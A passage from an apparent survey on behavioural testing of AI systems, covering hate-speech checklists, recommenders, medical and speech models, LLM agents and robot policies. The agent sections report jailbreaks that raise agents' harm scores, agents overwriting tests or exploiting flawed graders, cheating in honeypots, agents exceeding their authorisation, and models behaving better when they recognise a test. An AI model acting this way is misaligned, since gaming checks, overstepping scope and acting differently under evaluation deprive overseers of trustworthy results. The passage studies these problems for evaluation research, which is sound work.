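A high score on the checklist after such training is therefore poor evidence that the classifier has improved. A follow-up, *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023), found that mixing ordinary data into the second stage of training reduced the side effects, but still recommended against training on behavioural tests with the methods of the time. Developers can also train on the tests by accident, because HateCheck's cases are public.

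### Finding faults and estimating rates

Statisticians could object that a pass rate on a checklist has no population behind it. If a share wᵢ of real posts is of type i and the classifier gets a share aᵢ of those right, then

accuracy = Σ wᵢaᵢ

A checklist roughly estimates each aᵢ, but its designers choose the weights. Hateful cases make up 68.8% of HateCheck but only 5% to 6% of the two tweet collections. A program that labelled everything harmless would score 31% on HateCheck and about 94% to 95% on the tweets. Perspective correctly classified 89.5% of HateCheck's hateful cases and 48.2% of its harmless ones, or 76.6% overall. Reweighting those results to 5% hate gives 50.3%, but this doesn't predict Perspective's accuracy on Twitter, because most harmless posts there look nothing like HateCheck's deliberately difficult ones.

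Defenders of checklists can reply that the tests are for finding faults, not for estimating how often they occur. Flagging "No Muslim deserves to die" as hate speech is a mistake however rare such posts are, and a developer can start fixing it without knowing how common they are. Ribeiro and colleagues say that passing their fairness tests shows only that a system is "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". Röttger and colleagues recommend using HateCheck alongside held-out data, and consider it a misuse to base broad claims on good HateCheck scores.

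This reply is convincing for a developer looking for faults, but not for a company that advertises its pass rate. Even a developer needs a sample of real posts to decide which of twenty faults to fix first. Some comparisons within a checklist are more informative than the total. One of the BERT models was right on 34.9% of template cases about women and on 69.1% to 73.9% of the same cases about each of six other groups. Only the name of the group changed, so the mix of cases can't explain the difference.

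### Recommending products

Chia, Tagliabue and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond NDCG*, applied the idea to recommender systems with a software package called RecList. They could not reuse CheckList's general tests, because the same pair of running shoes may be popular in one shop and not in another, and even the product categories differ. RecList therefore uses each shop's customer sessions to learn which products are similar.

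Like the shortest-path test, a symmetry test is valid only in some settings, depending on the purpose of the recommendation. It suits recommendations of similar items, where two products should be interchangeable, but not recommendations of accessories, where the order matters. Someone buying a television may want a cable, but someone buying a cable rarely needs a television.

A right-or-wrong score is also too crude for recommendations. If a customer's next film was *When Harry Met Sally*, suggesting *You've Got Mail* is a reasonable mistake, while suggesting *Terminator* is a bad one. RecList measures how far a wrong suggestion is from the right one, using either learned similarities or the shop's product categories.

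Chia and colleagues compared Google's recommendation service with a simpler system, prod2vec, on data from a sportswear shop. Google's top ten suggestions included the next product 19.9% of the time, and prod2vec's did 19.7% of the time. Yet prod2vec did 40% better on rare products, while Google did 200% better on the most viewed ones. Google's wrong suggestions were also at a more suitable distance from the product in the cart, whereas prod2vec often suggested another product of the same kind.

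The distances came from a prod2vec model, the same technique that one of the competitors used, so they are not entirely neutral. Chia and colleagues checked some suggestions by hand, and they warn that the comparison was not good enough to rank the systems. The comparison still shows how a checklist can reveal differences between systems with nearly equal scores, but a shop has to decide whether it cares more about rare products or popular ones.

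### Patients and voices

For some medical predictions, a tester cannot assume that changing a patient's details should leave the output the same. In *What Do You See in this Patient?*, van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) tested three models that use hospital admission notes to predict diagnoses and the risk of death. They changed the patient's age, gender or ethnicity in 9,829 notes and left the rest of the text unchanged. Changing "he" to "she" should not affect the predicted sentiment of a film review, but in an admission note it may properly change the predicted risk of a urinary infection.

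van Aken and colleagues therefore gave up marking predictions right or wrong, and only described how they changed. For each version i of the notes, they calculated

cᵢ = pᵢ − (average p for the other versions)

where p is the average predicted probability of a diagnosis. One model gave men a lower probability of urinary disorders, which is medically plausible. All three predicted a lower risk of death when the note described the patient as transgender, probably because the training data contained only seven such patients and they were fairly young. The model with the best held-out scores was also especially sensitive to gender and ethnicity.

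A doctor still has to decide which of these patterns are harmful, but testers can sometimes specify a weaker relation. For example, the models predicted a higher risk of an irregular heartbeat for patients aged 73 than for patients aged 74. Testers can doubt such a sudden drop without knowing the exact effect of age.

Speech has a different difficulty, because a speaker's voice can change the emotional meaning of a sentence. In *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022) had a computer read CheckList's sentences aloud in a neutral voice and gave the recordings to a model that rates emotion. It is not obvious how positive "That was an excellent flight" should sound in a flat voice, and they did not set expected answers in advance. They called the exercise probing instead of testing.

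On a scale from 0 to 1, the model rated sentences with negative words at 0.395 for pleasantness, neutral ones at 0.565 and positive ones at 0.692, so it was using the words as well as the voice. Adding "not" lowered the ratings of positive sentences, as expected, but did not raise the ratings of negative ones. Negations were slightly more common in unpleasant speech in the training data, and Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to treat negation itself as a sign of unpleasantness.

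Adding background noise to speech is a valid invariance test for emotion recognition only if the noise doesn't change the emotion people perceive. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023) separates noise that leaves this perception unchanged from noise that alters it, and notes that the choice can change the conclusion about a model's robustness. Testers therefore need human listeners to determine which noises should not affect a model's predictions.

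### Language models and agents

Metamorphic tests suit language models because people can easily produce new text but can't easily label it all. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and uses 36 of them in about 560,000 tests on GPT-4 and two open models. In one case, GPT-4 gave different answers before and after a paraphrase when asked whether one statement followed from another, so at least one answer was wrong.

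The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average. When Cho and colleagues examined 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were real faults. Most of the others came from limits of the method, such as automatic edits that changed the meaning of the text, a problem that also undermined many synonym attacks on text classifiers. The false-alarm rate was similar to that for older language systems, and using a language model to make the edits did not remove the problem. The tests are still useful for finding possible faults, since they caught 11% of the failures that labelled data missed, but someone has to check these before counting them.

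Agents make it harder to say what should stay the same. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the same request can lead to different but equally acceptable responses. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites research in which agents took 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences of actions in ten attempts at the same question. A test that requires one exact sequence would reject many good attempts.

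*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) compares the final state of the agent's environment. If a request for the same flight is worded in two ways, the agent may search in any order and reply in any style, but both attempts should end with a confirmed booking for the right passenger. Tests that reword a robot's instructions need a similar rule for what counts as the same result.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, succeeded in 155 of 160 attempts (96.9%) on the original requests. This fell to 141 of 160 (88.1%) when Gupta reworded the requests, reordered their conditions, and added irrelevant details or corrections. Each set of attempts covered only 20 tasks, so the 160 attempts are not independent cases. Half of the attempts in each set also included deliberate faults in the agent's tools.

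Comparing single pairs of attempts would be misleading, because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time on identical instructions. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the other, the chance that two attempts have different outcomes is

2p(1 − p)

With p = 0.9, this is 18%, even if the wording has no effect. An evaluator needs to test each wording several times to separate its effect from ordinary variation.

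Some rules for agents avoid the problem because they apply to every acceptable attempt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample tests for whether an agent makes no more than five tool calls and reads documents only from permitted websites. A program can check these rules exactly. They are worth testing, but an agent could obey both and still fail to do the research its user requested.

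### Tests written by models

CheckList used a language model to help users write tests. Given "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa suggested words such as "enjoyed" and "regret", which a person sorted into positive and negative. Newer language models can propose whole metamorphic relations. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) describes a study of nine software systems in which ChatGPT suggested new relations, though experts still had to validate them.

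Research on program code gives some idea of how often model-written tests go wrong. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) cites research in which the share of invalid model-written unit tests was often between 34% and 62%, and presents a method that raises the share of valid tests by up to 39%. A valid test may still miss the fault. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), test suites from five models caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the models had inputs that triggered the faults and a description of the intended behaviour. These results concern code, so they can't be read as error rates for tests of chatbots or agents.

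Models can also help check the tests. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) prompts a model to reject any test case that scores responses on a requirement missing from the instruction. This could catch unfair hidden tests like those in SWE-bench Verified, but not an instruction that leaves out something users need, because the test would still match the instruction.

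## Safety tests for chat models applied to agents

Many safety tests for chat models resemble a checklist with a single expected behaviour: the evaluator sends a harmful request, and the model should refuse it. Evaluators who take a high refusal rate as evidence of safety rely on four premises:

- one prompt and one reply make up a complete case;
- any harm is visible in the text of the reply;
- a judge, human or machine, can recognise that harm by reading it;
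- the model behaves in the test as it would in use.

An agent takes many steps, so a complete test case is a whole trajectory. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that changing one input to an ordinary model affects only the output for that input, whereas a change at one step of an agent's task becomes part of its history and can affect every later decision. For example, if a search tool returns an error, the agent may try another tool, reach a different website and face a harmful choice that never came up in the evaluator's other runs.

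### Refusing a task and failing at it

A chatbot can do harm through its reply, for example by explaining how to buy a forged passport, but an agent can do harm while writing almost nothing, by sending a message or changing a file. An agent can also agree to a harmful task and then fail at it. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) therefore grades what agents do. It has 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment, expanded to 440 by varying the detail and adding hints. Each task needs two to eight tools, all simulated, so the email tool doesn't send any email.

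In the passport task, the agent has to find a seller, open a web page and email an order. A program checks that the agent used all three tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only whether the email orders the passport. The agent gets partial credit if it passes some of the checks, and its harm score is its average over all tasks.

The same language model separately checks whether the agent refused. Each task also has a benign version that needs similar skills. One asks the agent to find a consulate's website and email the consulate to report a lost passport. Agents almost never refuse the benign versions, so a low score on them indicates a lack of ability.

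If an agent refuses a share r of the harmful tasks and averages s on the rest, its harm score is roughly

H ≈ (1 − r)s

The two sides can differ slightly because an agent may complete part of a task before refusing. The table shows results without any attack for some of the models, all from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Harm score | Refused | Harm score when not refusing | Score on benign twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
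| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 83.0% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 91.0% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 7.4% | 75.5% | 29.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% | 91.2% | 33.2% | 38.6% |

Gemini 1.0 Pro refused less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had a lower harm score, because it was much worse at this kind of work, harmful or not, as its results on the benign twins show. If it had done the tasks it accepted as well as Claude did, its harm score would have been about 22%. A developer who improved Gemini's use of tools without changing its refusals would therefore have made it more dangerous. The comparison is inexact because a software error forced Andriushchenko and colleagues to drop about 16% of the tasks for Gemini.

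The score on accepted tasks can change a lot depending on which tasks a model accepts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted about one in seven of the public tasks and scored 91.0% on them, but it accepted about one in four of a private set and scored 37.4%. Its overall harm score was similar on both sets (13.5% and 12.0%). The benign twins are a steadier measure of ability because nearly all of them count toward the score.

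A refusal rate also doesn't measure when the refusal comes. A chatbot that gives harmful instructions and then apologises has already revealed them. An agent prevents most of the harm if it stops just before sending a harmful order, but none if it refuses afterwards.

### Which chat results carried over

To compare agents with chatbots, Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote most of their tasks as requests that a model could answer in one reply without tools. They also tried a jailbreak written for chatbots, with minor changes for tool use.

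| Model | Refused: agent → chat | Refused under attack: agent → chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% → 72.7% | 9.1% → 31.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% → 88.6% | 90.9% → 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% → 93.2% | 68.2% → 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% → 95.5% | 29.5% → 72.7% |

Without the attack, every model refused less often as an agent than in chat, so a developer who relied on the chat rate would have overestimated the agent's refusal rate. But the four models ranked in the same order in both settings. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set, accuracy also fell while the ranking stayed similar. The evidence for a stable ranking is much weaker here, since there are only four models and the three Claude models are within seven points of one another.

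Under the jailbreak, the models' ranking in chat no longer matched their ranking as agents. Claude 3 Haiku refused more than Opus as an agent but less in chat, so a buyer choosing the model most resistant to this jailbreak would have picked Opus from the chat results and Haiku from the agent results.

The jailbreak carried over well to several models. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score from 13.5% to 68.7%. On the tasks the model no longer refused, it scored 81.9%, almost the same as on the benign versions of the tasks. The jailbreak therefore reduced refusals without making the model less capable, unlike some jailbreaks in earlier research on chat models. It did not raise the harm scores of Claude 3 Haiku or Llama 3.1 405B.

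A simple defence from chat, telling the model to refuse malicious or illegal activity, also worked on agents that received direct requests. It lowered GPT-4o's harm score from 48.4% to 16.6%, although it hardly helped Mistral Large 2 once a jailbreak was present. Evaluators can reasonably use chat research to decide which attacks and defences to try on an agent, but they need new measurements of how well those work.

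### Graders that pass an agent for doing nothing

Grading an agent by the final state of its environment avoids the problem of judging harm from text, but an agent can reach the right final state without doing the task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found this problem in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In some of its tasks, a customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket, apply the rules and decline, which leaves the database unchanged. The grader also passed an agent that did nothing, because that left the database unchanged too.

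Tasks that require no change to the database make up 38% of τ-bench's airline section and 6% of its retail section. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. Nobody can tell from that total alone how useful the GPT-4o agent was. It might have completed none of the airline tasks that required a change, or as many as 56% of them.

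Zhu and colleagues separate two conditions that a score has to meet. Under task validity, an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability in question. Under outcome validity, the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. They examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found violations of task validity in seven and of outcome validity in seven. For some, they estimated how far the faults distorted scores:

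| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming jobs) | The agent can overwrite the tests | 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers but not the size or memory layout of inputs | 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | Grader accepts some wrong or empty answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low for one agent |

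In one WebArena task, the agent had to add the times for a walk from MIT to Harvard and a drive to the airport. The correct total was 63 minutes, but a language-model judge accepted the agent's answer of 45 minutes plus 8. Errors can also make agents score too low, as in OSWorld, where 13 of the 46 browser tasks no longer worked properly.

Faulty graders can make agents look more dangerous as well as more capable. CVE-Bench measures whether agents can exploit known kinds of flaws in websites. For one kind of attack, the grader looked for a delay command in the database's log without checking whether the database had run it. One website counted as breached if anything contacted a particular server, which the agent could do directly without breaking into the website. Zhu and colleagues removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points by correcting such faults.

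They also show how to report errors that nobody can remove. In a sample of 500 tasks from BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, 11.65% of the reference answers were wrong. If e is that error rate and p₀ the published score, they estimate the true score as

μ = e + (1 − 2e)p₀

This lowers the leading system's score from 74.9% to about 69%, with a range of 66.8% to 71.4%, and the system could rank anywhere from 1st to 13th. But the formula assumes that an incorrect verdict is equally likely for passed and failed tasks. A wrong reference answer seems more likely to fail a correct query than to pass an incorrect one, because the incorrect query would have to produce the same wrong result. The true score could therefore be higher than 74.9%. The example is better evidence that small leaderboard differences are unreliable than that the leading score was inflated.

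Graders that only read text have a similar weakness when used on agents. Santillana (2026), in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, compared two small language models on a tool-use measure that searched replies for keywords. The models scored 0.660 and 0.650. When he checked whether they produced properly formatted tool calls, one did so in all six examples and the other in none. The weaker model had received credit for naming tools in ordinary sentences. On a safety test, the same grader could count an attack as carried out when the agent had only described it.

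Running an agent that does nothing is a simple check for faults like the one in τ-bench. Such an agent should score close to zero on a capability test. On AgentHarm, it would get a harm score of zero, the safest possible result, and only its failure on the benign versions of the tasks would show that this score is not evidence of safety.

### The harness is part of what the test measures

An agent is a model inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, instructions and memory. ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the harness can matter. The benchmark puts agents in unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives results for the same model in two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The other, a provider adapter, also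 preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the 99.9% as the model's score. Raising the reasoning effort setting from medium to maximum added 24 points with the standard harness but only 0.2 with the adapter. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with an adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

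Running every model in the same harness keeps conditions equal, so it is a reasonable way to compare models. But that harness may lack memory that a commercial product would provide, so an evaluator who wants to know how an agent will behave for customers should test it in the harness they will use. To estimate the most harm a model could do if misused, the evaluator needs the strongest harness available, because an attacker could build one.

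Harnesses affect safety scores too. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added an instruction that did not mention safety but told models to reason about tool calls before making them, GPT-4o's refusals rose from 48.9% to 61.7% and its harm score fell from 48.4% to 32.8%. Harnesses can also lower harm scores by making a model less competent. The Llama models often got the format of tool calls wrong, which may explain why Llama 3.1 405B did slightly worse on the benign twins than the smaller 8B version (38.6% against 42.7%). The larger model might have been more useful and more harmful in a harness that suited it better.

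### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

In many chat tests, the evaluator samples one reply to each prompt. An agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and whether that matters depends on its job. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then over k attempts

chance that all succeed = pᵏ

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Agent benchmarks use pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the probability that all of them do. If each attempt independently succeeds 90% of the time, at least one success in eight attempts is almost certain, but all eight succeed only 43% of the time. Pass@k suits a mathematician who can check each proof by computer, since one good attempt is enough. An airline whose agent changes bookings needs every attempt to work, so pass^k is the more relevant measure.

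The chance of at least one success often matters most in a safety test, because someone who wants to misuse an agent can keep trying. If an agent carries out a harmful request on 10% of attempts, eight attempts give a 57% chance of at least one success. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured this effect with their jailbreak by keeping the highest harm score from five attempts at each task. Compared with the average across attempts, this raised the score from 65.1% to 79.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 67.4% to 90.8% for Mistral Large 2.

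Evaluators cannot tell how reliable an agent is from its average success rate across tasks. An agent with a 90% average might always complete nine tasks in ten and always fail the tenth, or it might have a 10% chance of failing each attempt at any task. The first agent would pass eight attempts in a row on 90% of tasks, and the second on about 43%. An operator could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but the second could fail on any task. Evaluators have to run each task several times to distinguish the two.

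But consistency alone doesn't show that an agent is competent. The agent that did nothing on τ-bench passed the same 38% of airline tasks no matter how many times Zhu and colleagues required it to succeed on each one.

As with false alarms, a test that finds no violations only puts an upper limit on their rate, and that limit depends on the number of independent attempts. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether agents facing a difficult or impossible task go beyond what they are authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. This is a large improvement, but GPT-6 Astra's true rate could still be above zero, and even a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 violations in a million such tasks.

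### When the agent recognises the test

These safety tests all assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. In 2025, Needham and others asked frontier models to classify transcripts as tests or real use, and the models' accuracy was well above chance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises this result. It does not show that models notice tests without being asked, or that they behave differently in them.

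*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, measures unprompted and prompted awareness of testing separately. For unprompted awareness, evaluators look for mentions of a test in the model's reasoning or output. For prompted awareness, they ask the model whether it is being tested. Asking can itself make a model suspect a test, as happened in *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a study of whether agents help to conceal crimes. When the researchers added a sentence asking models to say whether they were in a test, GPT-5.2 said yes in 7 of 10 attempts and was unsure in the other 3. But in the transcripts, models treated the added sentence as a sign of a test, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had suspected one in the original experiment.

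Awareness of being tested may also vary with the agent's instructions. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), the character that complained most openly about being tested was one whose instructions made it wary of exploitation. The paper suggests measuring awareness for each configuration instead of treating it as a fixed property of the model. This evidence is only suggestive, because each character answered each question once, in a single long conversation.

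*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes better evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In an experiment on covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks its instructions, researchers intervened on the model's reasoning instead of only measuring a correlation. Reasoning that mentioned a test could reduce covert actions, and removing such reasoning could increase them.

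In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task that offers an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a behavioural benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the other honeypots, but it did exploit a flawed grader in an ordinary programming task, so its low honeypot scores may partly reflect how easy honeypots are to recognise. The result for the added line comes from a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

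Recognising a test does not always make an agent behave better. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduced aspects of the incident that prompted OpenAI's new test. In one run, the model GLM 5.2 concluded that it was in an artificial test of its abilities and then tried solutions outside its permitted scope. OpenAI's agents had also recognised a well-known public test environment during the real incident. The researchers think awareness of being tested probably affected their results but was not the main cause of the behaviour.

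An agent's belief that it is in a test is a poor excuse for a bad result, since it may act on the same belief when the consequences are real. Anthropic also treated bad behaviour in tests as evidence about risk. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' abilities and risks, it raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

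Good results are harder to interpret, because the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that, judging from its internal activity, the model seemed to treat an audit as a test and let that affect a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no information about how recognising tests changed the model's behaviour. A model could recognise every test and still act as it would elsewhere, in which case its test results would remain a good guide.

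Some simple algebra shows why both figures are necessary. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests, misbehaves at rate b₁ in those and at rate b₀ in the others. Then

rate in tests = a·b₁ + (1 − a)·b₀

If the model never suspects a test in ordinary use, its rate there is b₀. The tests are most misleading if it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one, so that b₁ = 0. In that case

rate in use = (rate in tests) / (1 − a)

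The real rate would be about 1.75 times the measured rate if a = 43%, and 20 times the measured rate if a = 95%. At the level reported for Mythos 5.2, awareness alone would not turn a very low measured rate into a high one, but it could as a approaches 100%.

The calculation is optimistic because the model may recognise more tests than the investigators detect. It may also be best at recognising the tests in which it would otherwise behave worst, since the most tempting opportunities to misbehave can look the most artificial. If b₀ is higher in those scenarios than in the rest, the real rate could be much higher than the calculated one.

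Evaluators can try to reduce a model's awareness that it is being tested by making tests resemble ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), signs of this awareness in GPT-5.2 were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in traditional alignment tests as in real traffic. In simulated deployments, all three measures were within 2.6 times their level in real traffic. A good result from a simulated deployment is therefore more convincing than one from a traditional test, at least for the kinds of tasks users already bring to the model.

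Tests for dangers that seldom arise in current use are harder to disguise. The AI Security Institute's case study separates clues in the environment, such as unrealistic files, from clues in the task itself. An evaluator can replace the files. But if nobody yet gives models control over a high-stakes operation, a task that does so gives a capable model good evidence that it is being tested, however realistic the details are.

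## Behavioural safety tests applied to robots

A vision-language-action policy (VLA) responds to an instruction by moving. To test one, evaluators set up a scene on a real table or in a simulator, give an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove", and let the policy control the robot until it succeeds or runs out of time. They repeat these rollouts with the objects in slightly different positions and report the share that succeed. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, write this success rate as

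J = P(G(sₜ, l) = 1 for some t ≤ H)

where sₜ is the state of the scene at step t, l is the instruction, H is the time limit, and G is a rule that equals 1 when the task is done. The rule needs only one moment at which the bowl is on the stove. A robot that smashes a glass on the way there gets the same score as one that doesn't.

Safety tests for chatbots and agents are hard to apply to robots. A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs only movements, so evaluators have to recognise a refusal from an arm that stays still or backs away. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) adds that no content filter can undo a harmful movement, and that a safeguard that takes too long to compute may act too late. Physical trials are also slow, so evaluators usually run few of them.

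### What a few trials can show

*Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026), which proposes a training method for VLAs, uses 20 real-robot trials per condition. Suppose a policy succeeds in 18 of 20. Its measured success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The lower end is the true rate p at which 18 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

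190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.025

The upper end comes from the same calculation for 18 or fewer successes. A rival policy that succeeds in 14 of 20 trials has an interval of about 46% to 88%, so 20 trials per policy are too few to be confident that the first policy is better.

Small samples are even less reassuring when the event is rare and harmful. If a policy does something unsafe in a share p of trials, the chance of seeing no unsafe event in 50 trials is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% only when

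p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

A robot that does nothing unsafe in 50 trials could therefore still behave unsafely in about 6% of tasks. Lowering this upper limit to 1% takes 299 trials with no unsafe behaviour, the same number as for a monitor's false alarms.

Both calculations assume independent trials. In *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies*, Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos (2026) ran 500 simulated rollouts per condition, 50 for each of ten goals. A policy could almost always reach some goals and almost never reach others, so they treated the ten goals, rather than the 500 rollouts, as the sample. If outcomes within each goal had a correlation of 0.5, the 500 rollouts would provide only about as much information as 20 independent ones.

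When the same policy was retrained with different random seeds, its success rate stayed between 95.6% and 96.6% with English instructions but was 48.6%, 80.2% and 55.2% with Greek ones. More rollouts of a single trained policy would not have revealed this variation, which matters when comparing training methods.

### Moving the objects in a familiar scene

Researchers most often test vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a collection of 130 simulated tabletop tasks. Zhou and colleagues point out that its test tasks are the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects and backgrounds. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts that are hard to see. Tests of game-playing programs once had the same problem because they reused the training levels.

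Zhou and colleagues made larger changes to see what the policies had learned. Two widely used policies, OpenVLA and π0, usually succeeded on the standard tasks but always failed when the target object was moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator. For a newer policy, π0.5, the limit was about 0.4 units. When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper on empty air, and when they changed the instruction to "xxx", it still reached for the salad dressing.

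Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for some of them.

| Policy | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction rewritten | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% | 25.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
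| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 63.3% | 67.7% |

The changes also altered the ranking of policies, whereas the ranking of models had stayed nearly the same on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. π0-fast scored 8.7 points below π0 on the original tasks but 50.6 points above it once the camera had moved. Someone relying on the standard scores would therefore have chosen the worse policy for a workshop with a different camera position.

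Newer policies do much better on these changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an average of 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, although it still has trouble with new viewpoints and large rearrangements. On LIBERO-PRO, *Semantic Anchoring* raised π0's average only from 36.0% to 40.5%. π0 is an older policy, so this is weak evidence about the newest ones, but it shows how much the result depends on which changes the evaluator chooses.

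### Changing the words

Rewording a robot's instruction is an invariance test, like those on behavioural checklists. *CoBoVLA* (2026) lists earlier policies that succeed on 97% to 99% of standard tasks but on only 46% to 76% when the instructions are paraphrased. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove in every rollout when told to "fire up the stove", but in only 6% when told to "turn on the stove".

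Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of phrasings for π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons, so about 21 differences would be statistically significant by chance. To count a difference, they also required a gap of at least 18 points, and they removed cases where the new wording was ambiguous. Some of the smaller differences may still be accidental, but chance does not explain a fall from 100% to 6% with 50 rollouts per phrasing.

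A policy that ignores its instructions would pass every test of this kind. *Colosseum V2* (2026) found that paraphrasing lowered the success rate of π0.5 by an average of 19.16% on one-arm tasks, but that of a policy called ACT by only 0.28%, probably because ACT ignores the words. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks, although it fell on longer ones. Their conclusion that VLAs tend to ignore language completely is too strong, since rewritten instructions lowered the ten policies' scores by 14 to 50 points.

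Evaluators therefore also need a directional test, in which a new instruction should lead to a different action. When Fei and colleagues asked policies for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the policies often carried out the original task. Kirouane and colleagues deliberately gave one policy wrong instructions. On tasks where each scene had only one trained goal, it scored 84.6% with correct Greek instructions and 82.6% with wrong ones, so the 84.6% was almost no evidence that it understood Greek.

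The harder suite had 90 tasks. A policy that picked a task at random would succeed 1.1% of the time, but one that recognised the scene and ignored the instruction could reach 22%. A policy trained in both languages averaged 27.4% in Greek, 6.7 to 7.1 points above its score when given wrong instructions. That margin is much better evidence that the policy follows Greek than the 27.4% success rate. Even a large margin doesn't show where the remaining failures arise, since a policy can encode an instruction and still ignore it.

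Resistance to visual changes and resistance to rewording are also different abilities. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the policy with the best average on LIBERO-Plus ranked fourth on paraphrased instructions. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that vision-language models used as automatic graders can also give the same robot trajectory different scores when the goal is reworded.

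### Safe, or only clumsy

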